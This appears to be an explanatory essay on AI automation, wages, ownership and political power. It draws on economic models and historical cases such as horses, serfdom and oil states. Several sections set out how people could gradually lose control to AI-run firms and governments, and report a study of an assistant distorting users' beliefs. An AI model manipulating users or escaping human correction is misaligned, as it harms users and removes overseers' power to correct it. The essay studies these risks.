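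Allen's model produces the same recovery without unions or votes, because capital became plentiful. The dates partly support this explanation. Real wages began to rise around 1840, but most working men in the towns could not vote until 1867 and unions did not gain secure legal status until the 1870s, so politics is unlikely to have started the recovery by itself. It may still have kept the gains widely shared, and Parliament restricted child labour in factories well before wages began to rise. Allen's explanation does not extend to the cotton gin, because more investment in plantations would not have helped enslaved people, who could neither leave nor bargain.

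Workers' bargaining power also depends on their usefulness, because a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. Acemoglu and Johnson's remedy is therefore easier to apply before machines can do most work.

### The horse

The Nobel prize-winning economist Wassily Leontief predicted in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983) that the human role in production would shrink just as the horse's did when tractors replaced it. He had already used the comparison in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979) to criticise the usual measure of labour productivity, output divided by the number of workers. If a farm grows the same harvest with fewer and fewer horses, its harvest per horse rises even as horses become useless. Similarly, a rise in output per worker does not show that workers are becoming more valuable.

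Horses had survived earlier waves of machinery. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* recounts that 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and only one in 1833, after the railway opened. But the railways also created work for horses, which carried goods and passengers to and from the stations. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. In 1900, people could have answered fears about the horse's future by pointing out that machines had always created new jobs for it.

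The internal combustion engine could then replace horses at almost everything. Kilby (2007), in *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*, reports that the number of horses and mules in the United States fell 88 per cent, from 26.5 million in 1915 to 3.1 million in 1960. The change was gradual, and in 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor. Farmers were often fond of their animals, and the population could shrink without much killing because people bred fewer replacements. Inspected meat plants slaughtered only about 6 per cent of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940.

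Horse numbers have risen again since about 1960. Kilby describes a survey with a count of 9.2 million in 2003, although other counts are much lower. Most of these horses are kept for companionship or sport. In the terms used for long-run outcomes, they are kept dependants, and their owners' wishes determine how well they live.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), argue that Leontief overlooked several differences between horses and people. People can vote, revolt, and own the machines that replace them. Leontief had considered at least the vote, since according to *Jobs threatened by machines* (2016) he joked that horses with a vote might have got "the necessary appropriation from Congress".

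People also want other people to provide some services, such as teaching, therapy and live performance. In chess, for example, engines have been stronger than any human for many years, but spectators still follow human champions. Few players earn a good living from chess, though, so a preference for human performers does not guarantee work for everyone.

So far, the most important difference between people and horses has been that people can learn new kinds of work. A horse could move from coaches to delivery carts, but a weaver's granddaughter could become an accountant. That is why earlier machines, each built for a few tasks, left people with so much else to do. This ability protects people only while they learn new tasks sooner or more cheaply than machines do. A machine that could learn any new job as soon as somebody invented it would displace people as the tractor and the lorry together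 displaced horses.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

Some economists reply that people would still have work even if machines were better at everything. They rely on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade as long as their relative costs differ. In the following example, the AI is better than the person at both tasks.

| In one hour | Letters written | Invoices checked |
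|---|---|---|
| AI | 12 | 6 |
| Person | 1 | 2 |

The AI needs 20 minutes to check two invoices, and in that time it could have written four letters. The person needs an hour to check them, and could have written only one. If the person checks the invoices, the AI can use the 20 minutes to write four letters instead. Suppose it pays the person two of these. The person ends up with two letters instead of one, the AI's owner is two letters better off, and both sides have gained. (The trade also requires laws that let each side own things and enforce bargains.)

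The person in this example may gain from the trade and still not earn enough to live on. Suppose an hour of the AI's time costs $1.50. The person's hour of checking saves a customer 20 minutes of computing, worth $0.50. If the person asks for $0.60, the customer will buy the extra computing instead. If the person is starving and accepts $0.10, the trade still counts as a gain for both. Competition from machines therefore keeps the wage at or below $0.50, however large the total gains from trade become.

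The ceiling on wages is less grim than it sounds if prices fall too. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, the person's hour is worth only five cents, but letters also cost a tenth as much, so the wage still buys four letters. The worker can buy as much of what AI produces as before, but may be able to buy much less land, whose price need not fall. Better software can hurt the worker more than cheaper computing. If the AI learns to check 12 invoices an hour but writes letters no faster, the person's hour saves only ten minutes of computing, and the most it can earn is two letters.

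Tractors replaced horses because horses cost more to keep than their work was worth. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* gives an example in which a horse can plough one acre a day and a tractor can plough five. By ploughing that acre, the horse frees the tractor to carry ten ton-miles of goods, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing. But if carrying those goods earns less than it costs to keep the horse, the farmer is better off without the horse. Tractors also made hay cheaper by reducing the number of horses that ate it, and its price fell by half between 1910 and 1930. Shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time did not become cheaper in the same way. People likewise need housing as well as food, and cheap software would not provide them with housing.

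Wages could stay high if computing, or the energy and chips it requires, remained scarce. If other uses for those 20 minutes of the AI's time were worth $50, the ceiling would be $50. Wages could also stay high if machines remained unable to do important tasks, if customers insisted on a person, or if the law required one. In all these cases, demand must be large compared with the number of people who can do the work, or they will compete the wage down.

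### Restrepo's long run

Restrepo has since worked out what would happen if machines could eventually do everything. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to perform all valuable work with computing, and assumes that the world's computing power grows without limit. He includes physical work, which computers would do by controlling machinery. (He discloses that he sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic.)

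Some work, such as producing energy or advancing science, is a bottleneck. The economy cannot keep growing unless the supply of this work grows too or its price rises without limit. Other work is supplementary, meaning that the economy can keep growing without more of it. This may include literature, hospitality and, according to Restrepo, academic economics.

In his model, machines eventually take part in all the bottleneck work. If only people did one of these tasks, their limited number would hold back the whole economy, and the price of the task would rise until automating it became profitable. Comparative advantage does not prevent this. People would be like a small country trading with a very large one. The small country may specialise in one product, but the large country will keep making it too, and the large country's costs will set the price.

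When all work is a bottleneck, output in the long run is

Y = A(Q + Σ CEU(s)·H(s))

Here Q is the world's computing power and A is the output that one more unit of computing adds. H(s) is the number of people with skill s, and CEU(s) is the computing needed to replace one of them at whichever task requires the most. A worker with skill s earns A·CEU(s), which is the general form of the ceiling in the invoice example. Better machines used to make workers more valuable because people and machines multiplied each other's output. Now their contributions are added together, so Q can grow a thousandfold without raising anyone's pay.

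Labour's share of income falls towards zero, but not immediately. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and all the world's computers about 10^21. If replacing a worker took as much computing as a brain performs, replacing eight billion people would take roughly 10^26 to 10^28 operations per second, far more than the world's computers perform. Labour's share would fall to about half once computing matched that total. Restrepo also cites an estimate that computing might reach 10^54 operations per second in the very long run.

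Supplementary jobs might remain entirely human, but they would not pay better. They would survive because enough people would want to do them that the wage would stay below the cost of automation. Restrepo also doubts that the human touch would protect many workers. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if a tireless AI knew them perfectly and had the skills of the best therapists in the world. Some people surely would, particularly if they wanted company.

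Yet Restrepo also proves that if only computing and human skill are scarce, total wages would never fall below their level before AGI. If a group of workers left to set up a zone without AI and produced exactly as before, they could earn their old wages. But a competitive economy already uses everybody where they add most to output, so their leaving could not increase output. The workers must therefore be adding at least as much where they are.

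This guarantee applies only to the sum of wages, so some workers may lose a great deal. It also compares wages only with their starting level, so it doesn't rule out a fall from a later peak. If computing is plentiful and better algorithms arrive in sudden jumps, wages may rise well above the starting level and then fall sharply when machines become able to do the last task that only a particular group of workers could do.

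The most important condition is that nothing else is scarce. The people in the AI-free zone would need land, energy and equipment, and the AI economy might outbid them for all three. Restrepo acknowledges this but expects AGI to expand the supply of such resources. He also notes that the total of wages and land rents would still rise, though tenants could still be worse off because they pay those rents.

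A discussion under *Learning (more) from horse employment history* shows how this competition could lower wages. Let total output be

A_h·L^α·K_h^(1−α) + A_r·K_r

The first part comes from L workers with equipment K_h, and the second from fully automated production with equipment K_r. Investors put their money wherever it earns more, so as automated production improves (A_r rises), they give workers less equipment and each worker produces less. To keep the wage from falling, the productivity of people with equipment, A_h, must grow at least 1 − α times as fast as A_r. Economists often put 1 − α at about a third, so if automated production improved by 10 per cent a year, A_h would have to grow by more than 3 per cent a year. The discussion suggests 1 to 2 per cent as a continuation of the present rate.

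### Models with room for people

Other economists get better results for workers by changing Restrepo's assumption that machines can do everything at some finite cost.

| Model | What machines cannot do | Result for people |
|---|---|---|
| Restrepo | Nothing, given enough computing | Wages stay positive, but labour's share falls to zero |
| Korinek and Suh, unlimited complexity | There are always enough harder tasks left | Wages may rise forever |
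| Korinek and Suh, limited complexity | Nothing, once automation is complete | Wages collapse |
| Reply to Restrepo on physical work | At least one essential physical task | Human labour remains necessary |
| Human verification | Check their own work cheaply enough | People stay essential as directors and checkers |

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank human tasks by complexity and let machines work their way up. Wages then depend on whether automation takes tasks from people faster than investment makes people more productive at the tasks they keep. If task complexity has no upper limit and enough tasks are very complex, people never run out of them and wages may rise forever. But human brains and lifespans are limited, so it is hard to see how people could do tasks of unlimited complexity. Even so, a very long but finite list of difficult tasks could keep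 wages rising for generations.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) takes its name from the observation that some things any child can do, such as handling objects, are harder for computers than mathematics. If even one essential physical task can never be automated, people remain necessary no matter how much computing there is. A task that is merely very expensive to automate delays Restrepo's result but does not overturn it, as long as computing keeps growing.

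*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) responds to Restrepo's title by saying that people will be missed. It argues that human verification will be the scarce resource, because machines can produce work much faster than anyone can check it. People would decide what to aim for, inspect the results and accept liability for them. Human verification is scarce today, but people can become too slow or too weak to check machines usefully, as they did in chess, and customers may then prefer to have a second machine do the checking. People may be needed for liability for longer, because legislators can require a person to sign for the work and pay damages whether or not that person understands it.

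### Early evidence from the labour market

So far AI has affected some workers much more than others. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen examined American payroll records from the years after ChatGPT appeared. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones. Employment among older workers in the same occupations had not fallen similarly, and pay was affected less than the number of jobs. Young workers may be easier to replace because they have less experience and rely on what they learnt from books, which AI has also learnt. Higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom in technology may explain part of the fall, although the researchers tried to allow for conditions at particular firms.

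For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked official records of pay and hours to surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 chatbot-exposed occupations in Denmark. Workers who used chatbots earned about as much and worked about as long as comparable workers who did not, and the researchers could rule out average effects larger than about 1 per cent.

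The two findings are compatible, because a firm can stop hiring beginners without changing anything for its existing staff. Neither tests Restrepo's forecast, since the AI of those years could do only parts of most jobs. A lasting fall in entry-level hiring would still matter in the long run, because people who never get a first job cannot gain the experience that currently protects older workers.

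### Income from work and income from ownership

A falling labour share makes people poorer only if they own little capital. Suppose output per person is $60,000 a year, of which $36,000 goes to workers and $24,000 to owners of capital. If output rises tenfold while wages rise by half to $54,000, labour's share falls from 60 to 9 per cent. Someone with an average share of the capital then receives $546,000 a year from it without working any harder.

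Most people own less than an average share. Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote the economist Thomas Piketty, who finds that the poorer half of every known society has generally owned little more than 5 per cent of its wealth. With 5 per cent, the average person in that half would receive about $55,000 a year from ownership in this example. Brynjolfsson and McAfee also cite an estimate that the richest 1 per cent held 48 per cent of the world's wealth in 2014, which would give each of them an average of about $26 million a year. Even $55,000 overstates what many in the poorer half would receive, because many own nothing and the others are more likely to own a car or part of a house than a data centre. An article from the World Economic Forum (2015) raises the question of what would become of people without property if, like the horse, they were no longer worth their upkeep.

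Governments could spread ownership of machines, or the income from them, more widely. Restrepo mentions a universal income, or treating computing as a public resource like land. Alaska already does something similar with its oil revenue. Its voters approved a permanent fund by two to one in 1976, and in 2014 the fund paid each eligible resident $1,884.

Such a payment is less secure than a wage from an employer who needs the worker. In 2016 Alaska's governor cut the dividend roughly in half to help balance the budget. Residents could complain, sue or vote him out, but they could not withhold work, as employees can when an employer cuts their wages.

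## Could people lose influence without any conflict?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of the economy, the state and culture even if no machine wanted power. Companies, officials and customers could each adopt AI for ordinary reasons. If machines took over the work that governments and companies now need from people, they argue, even voting, which gave Alaskans a way to remove the governor who cut their oil dividend, could become ineffective.

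### How institutions could drift away from people

Large institutions give people much of what they want, though far from perfectly. They do so partly because people vote, protest and choose what to buy, and partly because the institutions cannot run without people. An employer has to offer enough to attract workers, a government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and a belief survives only if people hold it and pass it on. Kulveit and colleagues think the influence that comes from being needed is easy to overlook, because no society has yet lost it.

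Cheap AI labour would reduce people's influence. People would lose their wages and the spending power that came with them, so firms would have less reason to make what people want and more reason to make chips, power stations and other things automated firms buy. Governments would draw their taxes from AI companies and would no longer depend on officials who might resign or soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Culture could change too. A belief that harms its followers, such as a sect's ban on having children, usually dies out with them. Once machines can produce ideas and pass them to one another, a belief can spread even if it harms people.

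Each change would also make the others harder to correct. Today a government can tax a company that harms the public, and voters can replace a government that refuses to. But an automated company could use its profits to lobby against the tax, while AI-written news could persuade voters that human control is old-fashioned. If the state no longer needed those voters' taxes, it would have little reason to listen to those who still objected.

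Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while they control a shrinking share of the world's resources. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer meet their own needs, perhaps because automated firms outbid them for land and energy. People might accept a relative loss for decades because their lives are improving, and then lack the power to prevent an absolute one.

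Making AI obedient might not stop this. Suppose every shipping company tells its AI manager to keep the company in business. Without disobeying any instruction, each manager replaces its crews because rivals have done so, and lobbies against a tax that would support the replaced workers. An owner who dislikes the result can order the manager to stop, but will then lose customers to owners who didn't. Many AI systems also serve organisations, not individuals. In an online discussion also titled *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of the paper's authors says that organisations are much less aligned with people than they seem, so AI that served them faithfully could still disempower people.

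The argument depends on the premise that institutions treat people well because they need those people. Cotton plantations count against that premise, since they could not have run without the enslaved people their owners abused. Medieval Europe is a better test, because lords in different regions came to need their peasants more at about the same time.

### Scarce peasants

The Black Death killed roughly a third to a half of Europe's people between 1347 and 1351, and left lords with too few tenants to work their land. England's Parliament tried in 1351 to hold wages at their old level, but employers broke the law to get workers. Tenants left lords who would not offer better terms, and by 1500 serfdom had almost disappeared from England. But in much of eastern Europe, lords gradually took away peasants' right to leave. Russia completed the process in 1649 with a law code that let landowners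 recover runaways no matter how long ago they had fled.

The economist Evsey Domar explained the eastern outcome in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970). He argued that free land, free peasants and landowners who do no farm work cannot all exist together, though any two can. If land is free, a peasant can farm alone and keep the whole harvest, so no landlord can hire one for less than that. The landlord then has nothing left to live on unless the peasant cannot leave. By this reasoning, the plague should have brought serfdom back to western Europe too. Domar recognized this problem and concluded that politics also mattered.

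*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011), by Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky, models both outcomes. A shortage of workers makes each worker's output more valuable and forced labour more profitable. But it also raises what workers could earn elsewhere, which makes them harder to hold and reduces coercion. Either effect can be larger. *Was Domar Right?* (2017), by Alexander Klein and Sheilagh Ogilvie, tested the model with data from 1757 on more than 11,000 Bohemian villages and found more forced labour in villages with more land per worker.

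Being needed therefore helped peasants where they could leave and hurt them where lords could stop them. If AI made people's work worthless, the model implies that nobody would bother to enslave them, which is slightly comforting, but they would also have no better offer to leave for.

### Rioters and soldiers

People can also win concessions because they are dangerous. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that nineteenth-century elites gave poorer men the vote to prevent revolution. Elites could have promised to spend more on the poor instead, but they could have broken that promise once the threat of revolution had passed. The vote solved this commitment problem because it gave the poor lasting power over policy.

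Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found support for this in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015). In the Swing riots of 1830–31, English farm labourers burned barns and smashed the threshing machines that were taking their winter work. Aidt and Franck counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each English constituency and found that places with more riots nearby elected more supporters of electoral reform in 1831. Parliament passed the Great Reform Act the next year. The labourers did not get the vote, but their violence swayed people who had it. Kulveit and colleagues' premise is too narrow here, because the rioters had influence just as machines were making them less useful.

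Fear of revolt explains less about women's suffrage than about poorer men's. In *Conquered or Granted?* (2009), Adam Przeworski found that unrest often preceded extensions of the vote to poorer men, whereas parties tended to give women the vote when they expected women to support them.

Armies gave rulers another reason to bargain. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that European rulers granted rights in exchange for the men and money that war required. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays on AI and political power, cites the much older shift from bronze to iron weapons. Bronze was scarce, so bronze weapons favoured a small elite that fought from chariots. Iron was common enough to arm large infantries, and as those armies spread, power became less centralised and economic inequality fell.

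Britain introduced conscription in 1916 and in 1918 gave the vote to almost all men over 21 and many women over 30. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage show that countries that raised mass armies for the world wars taxed their richest citizens much more heavily than other countries did. People argued that if the poor had to risk their lives, the rich should give up some of their wealth. But Prussia conscripted men for a century while it kept a voting system that favoured the wealthy, and Black Americans served in both world wars while southern states prevented most of them from voting.

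*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), by Massimiliano Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, covers thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. Railways had made huge armies possible, and long-range, accurate weapons later made them less useful. Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960, and the United States ended its draft in 1973. Citizens of both countries kept the vote, so a right can outlast the need that helped to create it. But top tax rates fell a long way, and both governments still needed their citizens as workers and taxpayers.

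### Countries that live on oil

Oil states come closer to doing without their citizens' taxes. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government is funded mainly by income from such exports. The "resource curse" is the idea that this income leaves a country poorer or worse governed.

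Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Comparing countries with each other can mislead, because a badly governed country may depend on oil only because it has developed little else. So they followed each country over time, in some cases from 1800, and found no general tendency for oil to make countries less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that foreign companies had kept much of the money until governments took over their oil industries in the 1970s. They found that oil did help dictatorships survive after that. The dispute is partly about who controls the revenue, which is also an open question for AI.

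Oil money has not had the same effect everywhere. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were poor autocracies in the 1970s. Oman expanded its public services, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where a small circle around the president kept the money, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) lists Oman among the countries where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

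Eibl and Hertog attribute Oman's generosity to the threat of revolt. Its ruler was fighting a rebellion in the province of Dhofar when he began to build the new schools and clinics. Norway, by contrast, was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil, and its national fund now holds more than $300,000 for each citizen. Drago and Laine also cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

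The Gulf monarchies are an even clearer exception to the premise, because citizenship protects people there better than economic usefulness does. Foreigners make up the great majority of workers in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Neither economy could function without them, yet they cannot vote and have often needed an employer's permission to change jobs. Citizens, whose labour matters much less, receive generous public services.

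### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine think AI will put every government in the position of an oil state. They define the "intelligence curse" as powerful actors losing their incentive to invest in people once AI can do people's work. Suppose, as a simplified example, that twelve years of schooling cost a government $120,000 per child and raise the child's lifetime earnings by $500,000. At a tax rate of 30 per cent, the government gets back $150,000. If competition from AI cuts the gain in earnings to $100,000, the government gets back only $30,000, and the school no longer pays for itself. Drago and Laine argue that nobody with money will then have a reason to pay for the school, even if critics are right that parents will always want human teachers.

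Drago and Laine expect the curse to be stronger than the one associated with oil. Oil runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries, and people still have to extract it. AI and robots could replace workers, soldiers and civil servants. They suggest watching where governments get their money as a warning sign. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 per cent of Norway's and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's.

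They doubt that revolt would save people, though it may have helped Omanis. A frightened ruler can return to repression later, and AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could make an uprising hopeless. They put more hope in strong democratic institutions, and in technology that makes people more productive instead of replacing them.

The oil cases support part of this forecast, since they suggest that a government with an independent income can neglect its people if nothing else restrains it. They do not show that a working democracy will do so, and most of the countries leading in AI, apart from China, are democracies. But Norway is an imperfect guide too, because most Norwegians still work and pay taxes. No oil state has ever run without human labour, so none shows what a government would do if it did not need human workers.

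### Would owners and voters keep control?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people would keep economic power through what they own. If AI systems earn nothing for themselves, all income goes to the people who own capital. If they do earn money, governments can tax it at more than 50 per cent. If people still have the money, they also decide which films, news and companions AI companies can sell. Competition would not force people to give their property to machines, because they can tell an AI to invest their money and then never interfere.

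People could lose influence only if they no longer owned some of the capital, or if its owners stopped controlling it. Suppose people own 90 per cent of all capital, and AI-run organisations that no person controls own the rest. Both earn 20 per cent a year, but people spend a quarter of their return while the organisations reinvest everything. After fifty years people are about a thousand times richer but own only about half of all capital, and after a hundred years they own 11 per cent. A tax that took a quarter of the organisations' returns would stop people's share from falling. Whether people lose control would therefore depend on whether they let such organisations exist and could still tax them.

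One of the paper's authors, replying in the online discussion, expects society's refusal to give AI systems rights to be among the first safeguards to fail. In the critique's account, people might grow fond of their AI systems, come to think it fair for the systems to spend some resources on their own purposes, and stop listening to anyone who warns them about it. Owners can also fall behind without losing their property. English aristocrats owned most of the land and dominated Parliament before the industrial revolution, but much of the wealth it created went to other people. The aristocrats stayed comfortable, though, and the power they lost went to other humans.

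Critics also think truthful AI advisers would prevent a disaster that nobody wanted. They point out that only a few dozen people control the leading governments and AI companies. If AI advisers warned these people that they were about to lose power, they would have strong selfish reasons to act and would be few enough to reach an agreement. The critics conclude that AI that does what its owners want would be much more likely to concentrate power in a few hands than to take it from everybody.

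In the discussion, one of the paper's authors accepts that good advisers might be enough if cooperation requires little sacrifice. If it requires a lot, leaders might "walk into a trap with eyes wide open". Another participant doubts that an organisation could justify waiting hours or weeks for people to decide when AI can simulate the same meeting in seconds. Good advice also has to reach enough people. If half the relevant governments let their advisers negotiate a treaty to slow a race and the other half refuse, the race continues.

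For most people, it would make little difference whether they lost influence to machines or to a few dozen powerful humans. But human rulers would eventually die and could quarrel, and one of them might decide to share power again. Laws against monopoly and limits on executive power would also be more useful against human rulers than against an economy that nobody was directing.

Pensioners and young children are better evidence against the premise than ownership or advice. Rich countries spend a large part of their budgets on people who have stopped working, although by the arithmetic of the school example no government would pay a pension. Pensioners vote, and younger voters have parents and expect to grow old. Those reasons would still apply after automation, but only while somebody who cares about the person also has power. Children are safe because adults can protect them, and nobody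 would be able to do that if all adults had lost their influence.

Kulveit complains in *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* that people often answer the argument by assuming some other part of society will solve the problem. Someone who worries about wages trusts the state to redistribute income, and someone who worries about the state trusts voters or owners to restrain it. The complaint is fair when people rely on an institution without asking what would keep it working, but less fair to the critique, which gives a reason why the people in charge would defend their own position.

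Other critics question the argument's assumptions. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* objects that Kulveit and colleagues overrate how well institutions serve people today. If so, people have less to lose, but their institutions are also less likely to correct the problem. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that gradual scenarios all assume that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. The Swing rioters give some reason to doubt that assumption, since people who are losing their livelihoods may interrupt progress themselves.

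### Attempts to measure it

A slow loss of influence is hard to detect because elections, parliaments and shareholder meetings could continue as it happens. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), Subramanyam Sahoo describes a hypothetical future in which governments keep responding to visible emergencies while people's economic role shrinks unnoticed. Within thirty years, representatives still vote but only ratify what algorithms recommend. Kulveit's co-authors have been collecting early signs in their *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup*, including Albania's appointment of an AI system called Diella as a government minister. Diella began as a chatbot that helped citizens use online services, and its title alone does not show that it has any power.

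In the largest measurement so far, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for cases where the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Serious cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but they became more common over time, and users tended to rate such conversations more highly. The paper also suggests how this might spread beyond individuals. Teams of people and AI will compete with people who work alone before machines compete with people on their own. If the teams win but their work no longer reflects what their human members value, the economy could drift away from human values even while people still hold the jobs.

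Nobody has yet measured the political process that Kulveit and colleagues describe. They propose tracking measures such as how income is divided between people and AI, and how much lawmakers depend on AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says the idea still needs a formal definition, even for military systems alone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a scale from 0 (people have no meaningful influence) to 1 (they have strong influence), but placing a society on it requires judging which decisions matter and whose influence counts. The paper also separates how little influence people have now from how likely they are to lose it permanently. A country under a dictator would score low, for example, but its people might regain their power.

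### Comfort without influence

Suppose the process left everybody healthy, housed and entertained, but without the power to change anything important. This would still be symbiosis in de Bary's sense, but not mutualism, because machines would gain nothing from people. It would be commensalism if supporting people took nothing away from the machines, or parasitism by people if it used resources that the machines could have used to grow.

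Among the six outcomes, such people would count as kept dependants, whoever nominally governed them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises three ways AI could disempower people, which the philosopher Adam Bales distinguished in 2024. Machines might dominate people, make them unable to get what they want, or play the key role in deciding humanity's future. Comfortable dependants could get what they want, and perhaps would not be dominated, but machines would still decide their future.

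People would not lose influence merely by depending on machines. They already rely on pilots, surgeons and power grids without feeling ruled by them, and they might get better government by leaving most decisions to wise and well-aligned machines. The critique of Kulveit and colleagues even suggests that refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. However much work machines did, they would remain tools under human control as long as people could overrule them. But if people could no longer replace the machines or change their instructions, they would have no remedy when the machines stopped keeping them comfortable.

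## Has there been moral and social progress, and what caused it?

People who lost all influence would depend on the goodwill of whoever held power over them. Many writers think history gives some grounds for trusting that goodwill, because the strong treat the weak better than they once did. But these writers often conflate three claims: that lives have improved, that people treat each other better, and that people give moral consideration to more beings, such as foreigners, slaves or animals.

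Any of these can happen without the others. A vaccine can save children's lives without making people kinder. Two states may keep the peace only because each fears the other's weapons, and sympathy for animals may spread while the lives of most farm animals get worse. Only better treatment and wider consideration count as moral progress.

### Longer and richer lives

| Measure | In the past | Recently |
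|---|---|---|
| Children who die before the age of 15 | About half | About 4% |
| People in extreme poverty | About 80% in 1820 | About 10% |
| Adults who can read and write | About 12% in 1820 | About 87% |

Our World in Data's *Mortality in the past* (2019) collects estimates for societies as different as ancient Rome, medieval Japan and imperial China, and in all of them about half of the children died in childhood. The average across seventeen hunter-gatherer societies was 49 per cent. These estimates come from skeletons and incomplete records, but slow population growth supports them. If every couple had four children who all survived and had families, the population would double each generation. Couples usually had more than four, yet populations hardly grew, so at least half of the children must have died young. In 1950, the worldwide rate was still one in four. Niger now has the highest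 rate, at 15 per cent, while in the safest countries about 0.3 per cent of children die.

The poverty figures are less reliable. Voronoi, a data chart website, reports that eight in ten people lived on less than $1.90 a day in 1820 and one in ten two centuries later. Our World in Data's *Share of population living in extreme poverty* (2025) explains that the figures since 1981 come from household surveys, while earlier ones are reconstructed from national income and inequality. The World Bank has since raised its extreme poverty line to $3 a day at 2021 prices, which is still much less than a healthy diet costs, according to Our World in Data's *Share of population living in extreme poverty* (2026). HumanProgress quotes the bank's estimate that 9.9 per cent of people were below the line in 2025.

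Roughly 800 or 900 million people are extremely poor today, about as many as in 1820. But the world's population has grown from about 1.1 billion to more than 8 billion since then, so a person's chance of being extremely poor is much lower.

Early literacy figures are also rough, partly because historians often have to infer them from how many people could sign their names, but even large errors would not change the direction of any of these trends. Much of the improvement came from knowledge and economic growth. Discovering that germs cause disease, for example, did not require people to become more compassionate. But people also had to pay for clean water and for vaccinating other people's children, so better lives are partly evidence that people treat each other better.

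### Murder, slavery and the vote

The criminologist Manuel Eisner estimates that western Europe had roughly 20 to 40 homicides per 100,000 people a year in the late Middle Ages and about one in the twentieth century. Medieval coroners recorded killings fairly well, but historians often have to guess the size of the local population. The fall is too large for errors in population figures to explain all of it.

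Slavery was legal in most of the world in 1800. Mauritania was the last country to abolish it, in 1981, and no state now recognises a right to own people. The International Labour Organization and its partners still estimated that 50 million people were in forced labour or forced marriages in 2021. The psychologist Steven Pinker responds in *Frequently Asked Questions about The Better Angels of Our Nature* that a hidden and illegal practice differs greatly from one that governments openly approve. He has a point, since victims today can at least appeal to the law, though that helps little where the police take bribes.

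Hardly anyone lived in a democracy in 1820. By 2005 half of the world's people did, but only 26 per cent did in 2025, according to the V-Dem Institute's yearly survey (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026). *Democracy Report 2026* counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, and finds 44 countries becoming more autocratic and 18 more democratic. V-Dem asks country experts to judge elections, courts, press freedom and the like, and combines their answers into a score from 0 to 1. How far the world average score has fallen depends on how one weights the countries.

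| Weight given to each country | Highest average | Fall since then | Level in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for every country | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% | Same as in 1995 |
| By population | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% | Same as in 1978 |
| By size of economy | 0.60 in 2000 | 36% | Lowest in over 50 years |

The averages differ because democracy has declined most in large countries. Our World in Data reports that the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025, and India's 1.4 billion people account for most of that fall. The decline is much smaller if India is still counted as a democracy. The average that counts every country equally has also fallen, which India cannot explain, but it is still higher than it was in 1975.

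### Has war declined?

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Pinker argued that violence has declined at nearly every scale, from the family to the great powers. According to the Mershon Center's *An End to War?*, he credits the modern state, commerce and cosmopolitanism, which favoured empathy and self-control over predation and revenge. For war, he relies mainly on deaths relative to population. Kordunsky (2013), in *Study Challenges Theory Modern Nations are Less Warlike*, reports 70 deaths per 100,000 people in nineteenth-century France, 60 in the first half of the twentieth century and 0.3 in 2013. Nineteenth-century France was unusually warlike, so it is a poor starting point for a world trend, but the drop after 1945 is still very large.

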